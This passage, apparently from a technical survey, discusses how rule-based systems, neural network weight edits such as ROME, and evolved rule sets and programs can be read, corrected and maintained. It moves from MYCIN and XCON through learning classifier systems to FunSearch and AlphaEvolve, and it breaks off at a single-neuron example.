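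Davis had planted the error by deleting an existing rule, chosen to demonstrate many of the program's features. The example therefore shows how the method works, but not how often it succeeds on errors that arise naturally. The rerun also covered only one patient. Davis writes that one can rarely calculate how a new rule will affect a consultation, so repeating the whole consultation takes less work in the long run.

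The method also depends on the expert recognising which step was wrong and knowing what should have happened. *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985) proposes reducing this burden by storing a justification for each rule, which a program can use to construct possible explanations of a failure. TEIRESIAS instead prompted experts to type a reason for each new rule, and saved it with their name, the date and the patient whose case had led to the change. MYCIN's developers had sometimes been astonished by an old rule and unable to see why anyone had added it.

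### XCON and the cost of constant change

MYCIN had hundreds of rules, while XCON, a program that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure the computers it made, had thousands. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 3,100 rules a year, or 12 every working day. XCON continued to perform satisfactorily, but it became steadily harder to change.

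Most of these changes probably kept the rules up to date with DEC's products rather than correcting mistakes. Wright (1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40–50% of the knowledge about its products changed each year. When DEC replaced a component, a rule about the old one could become false even though it had been right when written. The developers then had to find every other rule that depended on the same component.

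Being able to read each rule was not enough for this task, because the text of a rule does not list the other rules that affect it, and 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs. XCON's rules also mixed facts about computers with tests that only served to make a rule run at the right time. A developer who changed such a test for a technical reason could disrupt the order of the configuration steps.

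DEC responded with a new rule language called RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit" (R1 was XCON's original name). In RIME, developers divided the work into named subtasks and stated each rule's role in a subtask. A rule could propose a step, rule one out, choose between the remaining steps or carry one out. This made the order of work explicit, much as separating medical strategy from medical facts did in Clancey's work on MYCIN. In 1987 DEC was still writing the RIME version, so Soloway and colleagues could assess its potential to be easier to maintain but could not yet report long-term experience with it.

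### Ripple-down rules

A group in Sydney developed ripple-down rules in the late 1980s, after struggling to maintain Garvan ES1, a conventional rule-based system that added clinical comments to laboratory reports. With ripple-down rules, an expert corrects a wrong answer by adding an exception to the rule that produced it, and nobody edits or deletes old rules. The system stores the case that prompted each exception, which is called a cornerstone case.

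Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, illustrates the method with animals. Suppose a system has learned these two rules:

- If it croaks, it is a frog.
- If it does not croak and has black spots, it is a leopard.

Someone now enters a toad that croaks and has black spots and short back legs. The system classifies it as a frog. To correct this, the expert must choose a feature that the toad has and the cornerstone frog lacks, such as short back legs. The system then adds "except if it has short back legs, in which case it is a toad" to the frog rule. The cornerstone frog does not match the exception, so its classification stays the same. The leopard rule is also unaffected, because a croaking animal never reaches it.

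This shows the expert the relevant part of a rule's hidden context during each correction, but later readers still have to work out that context themselves. After years of corrections, a path can contain exceptions to exceptions, some of which would be unnecessary if someone rewrote the rules from scratch.

The check also protects old answers only for the stored cases. Suppose the system had correctly identified 100 other frogs before it was given the toad. None of them needed a correction, so none was stored as a cornerstone case. If ten of those frogs had short back legs, the new exception would misclassify them as toads, and the check would not detect this. Someone would have to notice the next wrong answer and add another exception.

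Some versions give several conclusions for one case, so more than one rule can produce the same error. If one rule classifies croaking animals as frogs and another classifies fly-eating animals as frogs, a toad needs an exception to both. Commercial versions can copy a correction to the other rules automatically. Richards also describes a nested version in which one set of rules defines a concept, such as "mammal", and other sets use that concept in their conditions. This makes the rules easier to reuse. But much of the method's simplicity comes from keeping corrections separate, and in the nested version a change to one concept can alter many others, which makes it difficult again to keep them all consistent.

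Ripple-down rules nevertheless have a good maintenance record. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes PEIRS, which added comments to reports at a Sydney hospital from 1991 to 1995. A trainee pathologist built its roughly 2,000 rules, all but about 200 while the system was in use. PEIRS ended when the hospital installed a new information system that could not exchange cases with it. Its successor, sold by Pacific Knowledge Systems, grew to about 3,000 rules over eight years. Experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year, for a total of at most about 98 hours, or two minutes per rule. The largest rule base contains about 16,000 rules, more than twice as many as XCON.

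In *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, Compton, Peters and colleagues studied the company's logs and found that experts kept adding rules for years, and that the size and age of the rule base did not slow them down. Paul Compton, one of the method's inventors, holds a small stake in the company. The logs measure how quickly people add rules, not how often the rules are right. Across the company's customers, more than 80% of patient reports go out without a person checking them, so some wrong comments may never lead to a correction.

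This record is hard to compare with XCON's because the tasks differ. A laboratory comment usually depends on one set of results, whereas each step in configuring a computer can affect the next. Medical knowledge also changes more slowly than a manufacturer's product list. Ripple-down rules work well for adding an overlooked exception, but they help less if half of the old rules become false every year.

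### Editing a fact in a neural network

Researchers have also tried to make local corrections to neural networks, mostly to language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. ROME (rank-one model editing), a method from 2022, changes a single fact in such a model. For example, it can make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome" instead of "Paris".

A language model processes each word in many layers. Part of each layer turns the information about a word into a long list of numbers, k, and multiplies this list by a table of weights, W, to produce an output, Wk. ROME treats the table as a store of facts. The list k acts as a key that identifies the subject, and the output contains what the model associates with that subject. An edit has four steps:

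1. **Choose a layer.** Researchers run the model on sentences such as the one about the Eiffel Tower and save all the intermediate values. They run it again with random noise added to the name, so that it no longer answers "Paris", and then restore the saved values one location at a time. The locations that bring "Paris" back contribute most to the answer. ROME's developers found them mainly in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject's name.
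2. **Find the key.** The program runs the model on several texts that mention the Eiffel Tower and averages the lists it finds at that location. The result is k\*.
3. **Find the new output.** It searches in small steps for an output, v\*, that makes the model answer "Rome".
4. **Change the weights.** It alters W so that the key k\* produces v\*, while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

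The last step has an exact formula:

W(new) = W + (v\* − Wk\*) uᵀ / (uᵀk\*), where u = C⁻¹k\*.

The table C records which numbers in the keys tend to be large together in ordinary text, and using it helps to limit the edit's effect on common keys. For any key k, the output shifts by the intended change, v\* − Wk\*, multiplied by uᵀk / uᵀk\*. This fraction is 1 for the Eiffel Tower's key, k\*, and 0 for a key orthogonal to u.

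In a simplified case, keys have only two entries and C has no effect. If the Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0) and another landmark's is (0.6, 0.8), the fraction is 0.6, so the other landmark receives 60% of the change. Real keys have thousands of entries and usually overlap much less, but few overlaps are exactly zero. The edit is therefore like a ripple-down exception whose condition holds to a different degree for each subject. Nobody can tell from reading the edit which subjects it affects, because the condition consists of thousands of numbers and the edit can alter every entry in a table of millions.

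### How well the edits work

Researchers usually measure a weight edit in four ways. If the edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, reliability is whether the model gives the new answer to the edited question, and generalisation is whether it also does so when the question is rephrased. Locality measures side effects, such as whether the model still places the Louvre in Paris. Tests of implied facts, often called portability or ripple-effect tests, check whether the model also gives answers that follow from the edit, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Italy.

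ROME does not guarantee that implied facts will change. It chooses v\* to make the model answer "Rome", and the model may have stored the tower's country separately. In MYCIN, the new category affected conclusions about the other organisms because the rules that identified them used it. A rule base would have the same problem as the network if someone had entered the tower's city and country as two unconnected facts.

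*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) examines whether the high scores in earlier studies reflect how people use a model. In the usual test, the testing program gives the model the correct earlier words of the answer at each step and checks only the next word. A model that gets the first word wrong can therefore still score well on the rest. In the more realistic test, the model has to write the whole answer itself. The scores below are for Llama 2, a language model from 2023 in its version with seven billion weights, on a set of question-answering tasks called QAEdit:

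| Method | Edited question, usual test | Edited question, realistic test | Rephrased question, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 61.1% | 56.0% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 41.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 45.0% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 32.8% |

MEMIT extends ROME's approach to several layers, and MEND trains a second network to calculate the edits. FT-M continues the model's ordinary training on the new answer, but only in one layer. Both tests used the same questions, so the lower scores come from how the models were tested.

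The drop was smaller on CounterFact, an older set of invented facts, where ROME's reliability fell from 99.6% to 83.6%. But ROME scored only 45.2% on rephrased questions there in the usual test, so that weakness was already visible. FT-M did slightly better than ROME on QAEdit and CounterFact, while ROME did much better on a third set, scoring 74.1% against 56.2%. ROME's more elaborate calculation therefore did not consistently produce better edits than FT-M's ordinary training of one layer.

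These scores measure whether the model learned the new fact, not whether the edit had side effects. Each edit also started from a fresh copy of the original model, but an organisation maintaining a model would have to make many edits to the same copy. Every edit slightly shifts the outputs for some other keys, and over a thousand edits these shifts can add up to a large change. The model tested is now more than three years old, and current models may respond differently.

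### Retraining instead of editing

The usual alternative is to change the training data and train the network again, or to continue training it on new examples. Caruana and colleagues list three ways the pneumonia researchers could have changed the data. They could have removed the asthmatic patients, but then the network would have had no examples of asthma to learn from. They could have removed the asthma feature, but the data also recorded wheezing and chronic lung disease, and a network can partly infer asthma from those. Or they could have recorded every asthmatic patient as having died, to reflect the intensive care they needed, but Caruana and colleagues object that this confuses needing care with dying.

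None of these options provides data on how asthmatic patients fare without intensive care. Collecting that data would mean withholding treatment, which would usually be unethical. An expert who writes the rule "if the patient has asthma, admit" can use medical knowledge that the dataset lacks.

Retraining works better if correct examples are available. Suppose a company changes its refund policy and has thousands of decisions made under the new one. The network can learn from them how the change affects related questions, including some that an editor would not think of. But training can alter any weight, so old answers may change too. Fully retraining a language model is also expensive. Even the readable model that Caruana and colleagues built to predict hospital readmissions, with about 4,000 features, took two to three days to train on ten computers.

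Retraining a rule learner carries a similar risk. RIPPER's rules often change when the training data change slightly, so a person who has checked the old rules may have to start again. Caruana and colleagues also warn that removing a feature from their model and retraining it can change the curves for related features. Setting the asthma term to zero by hand, without retraining, leaves every other curve unchanged.

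### Finding the place, predicting the effect and checking the rest

A rule system's record shows which rules led to a wrong answer, in terms an expert can discuss. This works best when one or a few rules determined the answer. When many rules vote, as in the experiment with 400 random rules, an error may come from the balance of the votes rather than from any single rule. The experiments behind ROME also find places in a network that contribute to an answer, but they do not translate the contents of those places into statements. In addition, a place where restoring a value brings back the old answer is not necessarily the best place to insert a new one.

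It is easier to predict how many answers a rule edit can change than how many a weight change can. If someone changes the output of the multiplexer rule "00 0### gives 0", at most eight of the 64 answers can change, because the rule matches only eight inputs. In the small multiplexer network, changing one weight on the first address digit shifts a unit's sum for 32 inputs, and someone has to run the network to see which answers change. The limit on rule edits would also apply to evolved rules, which EVOTER suggests people could edit, if the rules match only once. But if rules trigger one another, or the system rescales their weights after a deletion, an edit can affect inputs that the edited rule never matched. The rules then lack semantic modularity, even though each is easy to edit.

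Both kinds of edit need testing, but a rule's condition helps testers choose which cases to check. If someone deletes the asthma rule from a set whose rules apply independently, only predictions for patients with asthma can change, so a hospital can compare the old and new predictions for those patients. After a weight edit to a language model, testers have no equivalent way to identify every question whose answer might change. They can only try a sample, such as questions about other landmarks in Paris, and may miss errors in questions they didn't think to include.

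## Evolved rules and programs that people can no longer read

An evolved model can consist of rules in the same "if condition, then action" form as hand-written ones and still be impossible for people to follow. The fitness score usually measures only performance, so duplicate rules and code with no effect survive as long as they don't lower the score.

### Single rules or whole rule sets

*Investigating the Impact of Independent Rule Fitnesses in a Learning Classifier System* (Heider, Stegherr and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two styles of learning classifier system, Michigan and Pittsburgh, named after the universities where they began. In a Michigan-style system, the population is a single rule set. Each rule has its own score, and the program copies, varies and deletes individual rules. Together the rules have to cover every input, but they also compete for a limited number of places.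 In a Pittsburgh-style system, each member of the population is a whole rule set with one score. On the 6-bit multiplexer, a Michigan-style program might copy the single rule "00 0### gives 0", while a Pittsburgh-style program would copy a complete set of eight or more rules.

A Pittsburgh-style program can keep its models short by lowering a set's score for each rule it contains. But because the whole set gets one score, a mutation that damages one rule can cancel out a mutation that improves another, and the program may discard the improvement. A Michigan-style program records how well each rule predicts, but it doesn't score the population as a whole, so its scoring doesn't reward a small population. According to Heider and colleagues, such systems often keep far more rules than the problem requires, including poor ones.

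### Why XCS aims at sixteen rules

Stewart Wilson introduced XCS, the best-known Michigan-style system, in 1995. On the multiplexer, each training cycle has five steps:

1. XCS receives an input, such as 001011, and collects the rules whose conditions match it. If there are none, it creates one.
2. For each possible output, it averages the payoffs that the matching rules predict, giving more weight to rules with higher fitness.
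3. It chooses an output, sometimes at random, and receives a payoff, typically 1,000 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. It adjusts the rules that proposed this output, moving their predicted payoff towards the actual one and updating their record of past errors.
5. From time to time, it takes two of these rules as parents and adds varied copies of them to the population. If the population exceeds its limit, XCS deletes other rules, mostly those with low fitness.

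A rule's fitness depends on how accurately it predicts the payoff, however high or low that payoff is:

| Rule | Actual payoff | Predicted payoff | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 1### gives 1 | Always 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| 00 0### gives 1 | Always 0 | 0 | Yes |
| ## #### gives 1 | 1,000 or 0, equally often | About 500 | No |

XCS therefore keeps the rule "00 0### gives 1", although it is wrong for all eight inputs it matches. The ideal population has 16 rules because each of the eight conditions appears twice, once with the right output and once with the wrong one.

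The wrong rules are useful during learning because XCS also handles tasks in which it receives only the payoff of the action it chose, not the right answer. If it deleted "00 0### gives 1", it would lose its record that 1 fails for these inputs and would have to test that output again. UCS, which Schönberner and colleagues describe as a simplified version of XCS for supervised classification, receives the right answers with its training data, so it doesn't need the wrong rules.

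Readers of XCS's rules also need each rule's predicted payoff. If the predicted payoff is 0, the rule "00 0### gives 1" means "do not answer 1 here". Without the payoffs, half of the 16 rules in the ideal population are false.

The working population is much larger than 16 rules, with a common limit for the 6-bit multiplexer being 400, counting copies. XCS needs the extra room because a new rule must go through many trials before its estimates are reliable, and because spare copies protect a good rule from accidental deletion. Evolution also continues after XCS has found the 16 rules, so the population always contains recent variants that XCS has not yet deleted. Some of the surplus rules are correct, such as "0# 11## gives 1", but the 16 already cover their inputs.

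### Subsumption and compaction

XCS removes some of this surplus while it learns. Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata (2026) explain in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* that a parent rule subsumes its offspring if the parent's condition contains the offspring's and the parent is accurate and experienced enough. XCS then discards the offspring and usually raises the parent's numerosity, the number of copies that one stored rule represents.

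The rule "00 0### gives 0" can subsume 3³ − 1 = 26 narrower rules, because each of its three open digits can stay open or be set to 0 or 1. It can't subsume "0# 00## gives 0", which also matches inputs with address 1, so overlapping rules remain. Subsumption works even less well for measured quantities. If one rule covers ages 20 to 40 and another covers ages 21 to 41, neither contains the other, so both stay in the population even though a reader would see them as the same rule.

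After training, compaction deletes rules that can be removed without making the predictions less accurate. On the multiplexer, it could reduce a population to the eight correct rules that no other rules can replace, since the eight wrong ones are no longer needed once learning has stopped. Heider and colleagues note that most compaction methods work only for classification, where the output is a category, and don't suit systems that predict a number.

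### Populations of thousands

XCSF is a version of XCS that predicts numbers. Each of its rules has a range for every feature and a linear formula that applies within those ranges. Shiraishi and colleagues ran XCSF without compaction on an artificial function with ten inputs. With 125 examples, nine-tenths of them used for training, it ended with 3,164 rules, or about 28 for each training example.

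The number of rules XCSF ended with depended heavily on the limit it was given. On the same kind of function with 20 inputs, it ended with 5,283 rules when the limit was 6,400 and 15,690 when the limit was 19,680, about four-fifths of the limit in both cases. The number of rules is therefore not a reliable measure of how complicated the function is.

The researchers' own system, KACS, reduces the number of rules by giving each rule only one input to test. Covering a space with ten inputs in ranges of a tenth each could take 10¹⁰ rules. KACS instead uses a theorem by Kolmogorov and Arnold, which states that any continuous function of n inputs can be written as

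f(x) = Σ Φ_q( Σ ψ_{q,p}(x_p) ), with q from 1 to 2n + 1 and p from 1 to n.

Each inner function ψ turns one input into a number. KACS adds these numbers in groups, passes each sum through an outer function Φ, and adds the results. With ten inputs, there are 210 inner functions and 21 outer ones. If each function needs ten rules, the model has 2,310 rules in total.

Shiraishi and colleagues compared the resulting rule counts with those of SupRB, a system that its developers designed to produce small rule sets:

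| Dataset | Features | XCSF | XCSF after compaction | KACS | SupRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 4 | 1,898 | 1,923 | 1,927 | 5.5 |
| Aerofoil noise | 5 | 2,000 | 1,618 | 1,434 | 43.3 |
| Concrete strength | 8 | 2,837 | 482 | 1,416 | 42.1 |
| Cooling load of buildings | 8 | 2,985 | 708 | 1,014 | 20.1 |
| Protein structure | 9 | 3,001 | – | 1,405 | 45.7 |
| Parkinson's symptoms | 18 | 4,422 | – | 3,564 | 38.8 |

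The numbers for SupRB and compacted XCSF come from earlier experiments with different settings, so small differences mean little, but SupRB's rule sets are smaller by a factor of 11 to 350. XCSF's excess rules are clearest in the power plant data. Heider and colleagues say that a single rule can predict this nearly linear dataset acceptably, yet the XCSF model had more than 1,900 rules even after compaction.

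Shiraishi and colleagues acknowledge that a KACS population of about 1,000 rules is not directly readable, but they describe the model as structured and easy to plot. For the power plant, it consists of 45 curves with about 43 rules each, and a person can draw and inspect any curve. One might show how the model transforms air temperature. But the result has no name, and each outer curve takes the sum of four such results as its input. To follow one prediction, a reader would have to trace 36 inner curves into nine outer ones.

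### How many rules readers will accept

In *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*, Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022) asked staff at REHAU, a plastics manufacturer, what size of rule-based model would be too large. The company planned a system to recommend machine settings, such as the pressure at which a machine pushes molten plastic through a die. After a pilot interview, the researchers interviewed four people with experience in production, process engineering or data analysis.

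The answers depended on who would use the model. The interviewees thought machine operators would not mind how many rules it contained, as long as only a few applied at once. One interviewee put that limit at four. They expected process engineers to want to study the whole model, and two interviewees set a limit of 15 to 20 rules for the pressure problem. Two data specialists considered 30 to 100 rules highly complex. One of them also preferred many dissimilar rules to rules that overlap heavily.

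These are opinions from four people at one company, and nobody tested whether they could use a model of the size they named. By their standards, SupRB's rules for the power plant are short enough for an engineer, but its 42 rules for concrete are too many. There is also more to read than the number of rules suggests. Each rule for concrete has a lower limit, an upper limit and a weight in its formula for each of eight features, which makes 24 numbers per rule and about 1,000 for the whole set. The interviewees wanted rules in which only three or four features had large weights.

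### How SupRB separates searching from choosing

In XCS, the evolving population of rules is also the finished model. SupRB separates the two by alternating between searching for good rules and searching for a good combination of them. Heider and colleagues describe both systems.

To find a rule, SupRB picks a training example, favouring those that the current model predicts badly, and places a rule around it. It then creates 20 variants with randomly widened ranges, takes the best as the next parent, and repeats this until the results stop improving. The score of a rule is

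F = (1 + α²) · A · V / (α² · A + V).

A measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 and falls as the rule's mean squared error rises. V is the share of the input space that the rule covers, and α determines how much this share counts. Heider and colleagues found that α = 0.05 suited most of their datasets. With that value, four possible rules would score as follows:

| Accuracy A | Share covered V | Score F |
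|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10% | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 1% | 0.74 |
| 0.60 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.1% | 0.28 |

The most accurate rule gets the lowest score because it covers so little. This scoring discourages the specialised rules that make other evolved populations long. Since each rule's score doesn't depend on any other rule, damage to one rule can't hide an improvement to another.

SupRB adds each finished rule to a pool and never changes it again. A second evolutionary search then selects rules from the pool. Its genotype is a string of ones and zeros that marks which rules are in the model. Its score depends on both the prediction error and the number of rules. In the experiments by Heider and colleagues, the pool grew to 128 rules. Rules that the second search leaves out stay available for later combinations, but nobody has to read them. The model still combines the selected rules through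 a weighted sum.

HEROS, a newer system that Schönberner and colleagues describe, also works in two phases. On some noisy classification tasks, it performed better than ExSTraCS, an established Michigan-style system, with a population only a tenth the size. On multiplexers, its populations were again much smaller, but ExSTraCS performed better on three of the five versions tested. Schönberner and colleagues consider large populations a continuing problem for the field and say that two-phase systems are not yet fully established.

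### Rules with neural parts and unnamed features

Even a small set of rules is hard to read if the rules contain neural networks. A neural condition uses a network's output in place of a readable test such as "temperature between 20 and 25". A network can also supply a rule's action or prediction.

In an experiment summarised by Schönberner and colleagues, Schönberner and Tomforde switched off evolution in XCSF, so that it created rules only when no existing rule matched, with randomly sized ranges. On tasks that require a sequence of actions, XCSF with linear formulas needed evolution to perform well. With neural networks in place of the formulas, it did as well or better without evolution, using fewer than 60 rules on average. Someone could easily read the conditions of those rules but would learn little about the task, because their boundaries were random and the networks had done most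 of the learning. Kovacs and Kerber's 400 random rules had similarly reached full accuracy through their weights.

In other systems, the rules are simple but their inputs are unlabeled numbers. Schönberner and colleagues describe one that trains a neural network to compress images into a short list of numbers, then trains XCSF on those numbers. A rule might be "if feature 3 is between −0.2 and 0.7, move left". A reader can check whether the condition holds, but it does not refer to anything visible in the image. The researchers also tried shrinking the images instead, which worked well and kept each number tied to a place in the image. They expected compression to do better in complex environments, where a shrunken image would lose too much detail.

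Another project that evolved compressed representations partly remedied this problem by converting each evolved example back into the original kind of data, so that a person could inspect what the numbers stood for. This works better for single examples than for rules, because a range of values for one compressed feature can correspond to many different images.

ROIL, a system by Tianrungroj and Iba, has the opposite difficulty. Anyone can read its rules, which are sentences in ordinary language, but a language model decides whether a rule matches the current situation. For example, the rule "if the room is untidy, look for the keys under the clothes" has no threshold for "untidy", so the reader can't calculate when it will apply. Even a fuzzy rule has a printed curve that shows how well a value fits the word "large", but in ROIL that information is in the language model's weights. ROIL did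 better than an established way of using language models for the same text-based tasks. Evolving its rules brought no further gain.

### Rule languages made for readers

Some researchers tried to keep evolved results readable by restricting the language they were written in. SAMUEL, which John Grefenstette and colleagues developed at the US Naval Research Laboratory around 1990, evolved whole strategies for tasks such as steering an aircraft away from a missile. Its rules used named measurements, for example "if the missile's range is between these values and its speed is between those, turn by this angle". Earlier systems had often used strings of binary digits. The symbolic language let people add their own rules to the starting population and read the rules that evolved. SAMUEL also gave each rule a strength based on the results of earlier trials and used these strengths when rules disagreed,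 so the aircraft's behaviour depended on more than the text of the strategy.

In GIL, which Cezary Janikow published in 1993, the changes made by evolution were meaningful as well, because a person could describe each one as making the rules more general or more specific. GIL used a rule language from Michalski's work and replaced random changes to a code with logical operations, such as dropping a test from a rule, splitting one rule into two, or extending the range of values that a test accepts. It was more likely to generalise when a rule set missed positive examples and to specialise when it covered negative ones.

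Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen (2022), in *EVOTER*, used a richer language. A condition can compare a feature with a constant or with another feature, multiply features by coefficients, raise them to a power, and refer to their values at earlier times. This can make a rule set very short. To balance a pole on a moving cart, EVOTER evolved the following controller:

- If 0.11 × (cart velocity)³ < 0.87 × pole angle, push left.
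- Otherwise, push right.

A decision tree would need many tests to approximate the curved boundary that the first line defines. But a shorter rule isn't always easier to follow. Shahrzad and colleagues measure the size of a rule set by counting its conditions, so the cart rule has a size of one, the same as "age over 65". Most people could apply the age rule in their heads, but few could apply the cart rule that way.

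### Bloat

Genetic programming evolves programs, often as trees in which each node is an operation or an input. These trees tend to grow much faster than their performance improves, which researchers call bloat. Much of the added code has no effect. For example, "A and (B or not B)" always gives the same result as "A". One explanation is that such code, like the spare rules in an evolved rule list, protects the useful parts when two programs exchange branches. Another is that there are many more long programs than short ones with the same behaviour, so random variation produces the long ones more often.

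William Langdon tested how large evolved programs can grow on the 6-bit multiplexer, a function that a person can state in eight short rules. In 2017 he reported runs of up to 100,000 generations in which some programs computing this function grew to more than 100 million nodes.

Evolved rule sets contain redundant code too. Shahrzad and colleagues chose lists of rules partly to avoid the bloat of program trees. Their system, EVOTER, rejects mutations that would create a contradiction or repeat a condition, excludes rules that have never applied from reproduction, and looks for equivalent rules to delete. Much redundancy remains, however. In their example for the game Flappy Bird, the first rule has nine conditions for flapping. One requires 0.99 times the distance to the next pipe to be less than 0.93 times a certain height, and another requires it to be less than 0.83 times the same height,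 which makes the first unnecessary. Three more conditions limit the bird's position relative to one pipe, and the strictest makes the other two unnecessary. A reader can therefore delete three of the nine conditions without changing when the rule applies.

Shahrzad and colleagues used EVOTER to evolve a rule list that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care. It has 16 rules and a default, and the first matching rule determines the prediction. Rule 3 predicts "low" if the current mean pressure is below 72.75. Rules 12 and 16 begin with the same test and add another, so they can never apply. Rule 7 can't either, because rule 6 already covers all of its cases. Shahrzad and colleagues report that emergency physicians found the rules meaningful, but a reader has to compare rules up to 13 places apart to see that three of them never matter.

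EVOTER counts how often each rule applies and can use these counts to shorten the finished set. In one example, it chose between two interventions for patients with heart failure, one targeting ejection fraction (a measure of how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat) and the other serum creatinine (an indicator of how well the kidneys work). Removing rules that had not applied to any of 300 patients reduced the set from 47 rules to 29, including the default. On average, about four rules applied to each patient, which is just within the limit mentioned at REHAU. Shahrzad and colleagues call the shorter set functionally equivalent, but the counts establish this only for those 300 patients, and a deleted rule might have applied to another patient.

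The 29 rules can still be simplified. If several rules apply, the one with the highest coefficient takes precedence. Every rule for ejection fraction has a coefficient of at least 0.21, while the two rules for serum creatinine have 0.03 and 0.04. These two therefore matter only if no rule for ejection fraction applies, and then the default is serum creatinine anyway. The whole set amounts to "if any of these 26 conditions holds, choose ejection fraction, otherwise serum creatinine", though the printed coefficients make this hard to see.

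Some of the conditions are also hard to interpret. "0.46 × smoking ≤ 0.50 × diabetes" fails only for smokers who don't have diabetes, but a reader can work this out only by knowing that each feature is either 0 or 1. Another condition compares a patient's rescaled age with their rescaled platelet count, and has no obvious medical meaning.

### Translating and editing EVOTER's rules

Shahrzad and colleagues also evolved rules that recommend drugs for hospital patients with diabetes. They printed one set of six rules and a default, and a domain expert rewrote it in plain English. This is a useful test of readability because anyone can compare the two versions.

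The printed rules don't match the expert's translations. As printed, rule 5 prescribes tolazamide if the indicator for "aged 80 to 90" is at least 2.29 times the indicator for "newborn admission". Each indicator is 1 if the description fits the patient and 0 if it doesn't, so the rule applies to everyone except newborns, for whom the first indicator would have to be at least 2.29. The expert translated the rule as "if the admission type is newborn, prescribe tolazamide", which is the reverse. Rule 4 has the same problem. Either the printed comparison signs or the translations must be wrong.

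Rule 6 matters more because Shahrzad and colleagues use it to show that readers can detect bias. One of its conditions excludes Asian patients. The researchers say that race is medically relevant here, but that a reader could spot and remove such a condition where it is not. Another condition in the rule is "0.03 × Hispanic ≤ 0.76 × emergency room", which the expert translated as "was admitted in emergency". As printed, this condition fails only for Hispanic patients who did not arrive through the emergency room. If the signs are right, the expert's translation leaves out a second condition that depends on race.

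The printed diabetes rules also omit the coefficients used to choose between competing actions, so a reader can't tell which drug a patient would get if several rules applied.

Shahrzad and colleagues write that it may be possible to edit EVOTER's rules directly, to remove biases or add safety limits. They did not test this in their experiments, and they list an editing tool among their plans for future work. The diabetes example suggests that a test should measure whether an expert can correctly predict what an edit will change, as well as whether the expert can make the edit.

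EVOTER evolved the heart-failure and diabetes rules by scoring each candidate with a second model that predicted what would happen to the patients, not by trying treatments and measuring the results. For heart failure, the second model was a large collection of decision trees whose predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the real outcomes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For diabetes, it was a neural network that was right about 80% of the time. If the second model is wrong about a group of patients, evolution can produce a clear rule that scores well because of the error, and readers can't detect this from the rule's text.

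### Thompson's circuit

The systems described so far at least start from symbols. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved an electronic circuit whose behaviour did not follow from its logical design. He used a chip whose connections a program can rearrange, and let evolution configure an area of 100 cells. The genotype was a string of 1,800 bits that set which simple logical operation each cell performed and how it connected to its neighbours. The circuit had to give one steady output for a 1,000-hertz tone and another for a 10,000-hertz tone.

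An engineer would normally solve this by using a clock to measure the time between changes in the signal. Thompson gave the circuit no clock, and its cells reacted far faster than the tones changed. After several thousand generations, the circuit nevertheless distinguished the tones almost perfectly.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed cells at a constant value and checked whether the circuit still worked. Fewer than 40 of the 100 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connection that could carry a signal to the output, yet the circuit worked less well without them. It also worked less well when he moved the same configuration to another part of the chip, or when the temperature went outside the range in which it had evolved. The circuit apparently relied on physical properties of that particular piece of silicon, which the logical design does not describe.

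Newell had warned that some behaviour makes sense only at a lower level of description, and this circuit is an example. An observer can describe its task in one sentence at the knowledge level, and the 1,800 bits specify its logic completely, but neither description explains why an unconnected cell matters. Explaining that requires studying the chip as an electrical object. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later did so and explained only part of how the circuit worked.

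The complete genotype of Thompson's circuit isn't enough to work out the circuit's output, whereas a patient reader can in principle work out the output of a large rule population, such as 3,000 XCSF rules, from the rules' text and weights.

### Programs that language models write

In more recent systems, a language model makes the changes that random mutation used to make. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, evolves a short function inside a human-written program. It shows the language model some of the best versions and prompts it for a better one. It runs and scores each new version and stores the good ones for later rounds. Because the language model was trained on code that people wrote, the results look like ordinary source code, with named variables and often comments.

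In some cases, people have learned from reading this code. One FunSearch program packs items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. A standard method puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. The developers read the evolved function and found that it uses a nearly full bin only if the item fits very tightly, and otherwise leaves a larger gap that a later item can fill. In a mathematical problem about sets of points, they noticed that the evolved code treated groups of coordinates symmetrically. They used this symmetry to narrow the next search, which then found a better solution.

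AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, can change whole files of code rather than just one short function. One of its results was a short function that helps assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The developers say they preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers could interpret it, debug it and predict what it would do. Open-source systems that work on the same principle, such as OpenEvolve and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, followed the same year.

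Readable code can still produce an unreadable result. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known before. A programmer can read the program, but the method it found is a large table of coefficients. Anyone can verify the table by carrying out the algebra, although this doesn't explain why 48 multiplications are enough.

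Most evidence on how well people understand evolved code comes from the developers, who chose the examples. Reading one good function and describing its strategy is also easier than predicting its output for a difficult input or finding a fault in several hundred lines. The experiments on rules suggest caution, since many people who predicted a model's decisions well described the wrong rule. A meaningful variable name or comment in evolved code could mislead readers in a similar way. The evaluator scores what the program does when it runs, so an inaccurate comment does not lower the program's score.

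## How much of a neural network can be restated as rules

### One neuron

Consider a single unit with four inputs, A to D, each either on (1) or off (0). Its weights are 3, 3, 3 and 1, and it switches on when the weighted sum reaches 5. Any two of A, B and C give at least 6, which is enough, while one of them together with D gives only 4. Three rules therefore describe the unit completely:
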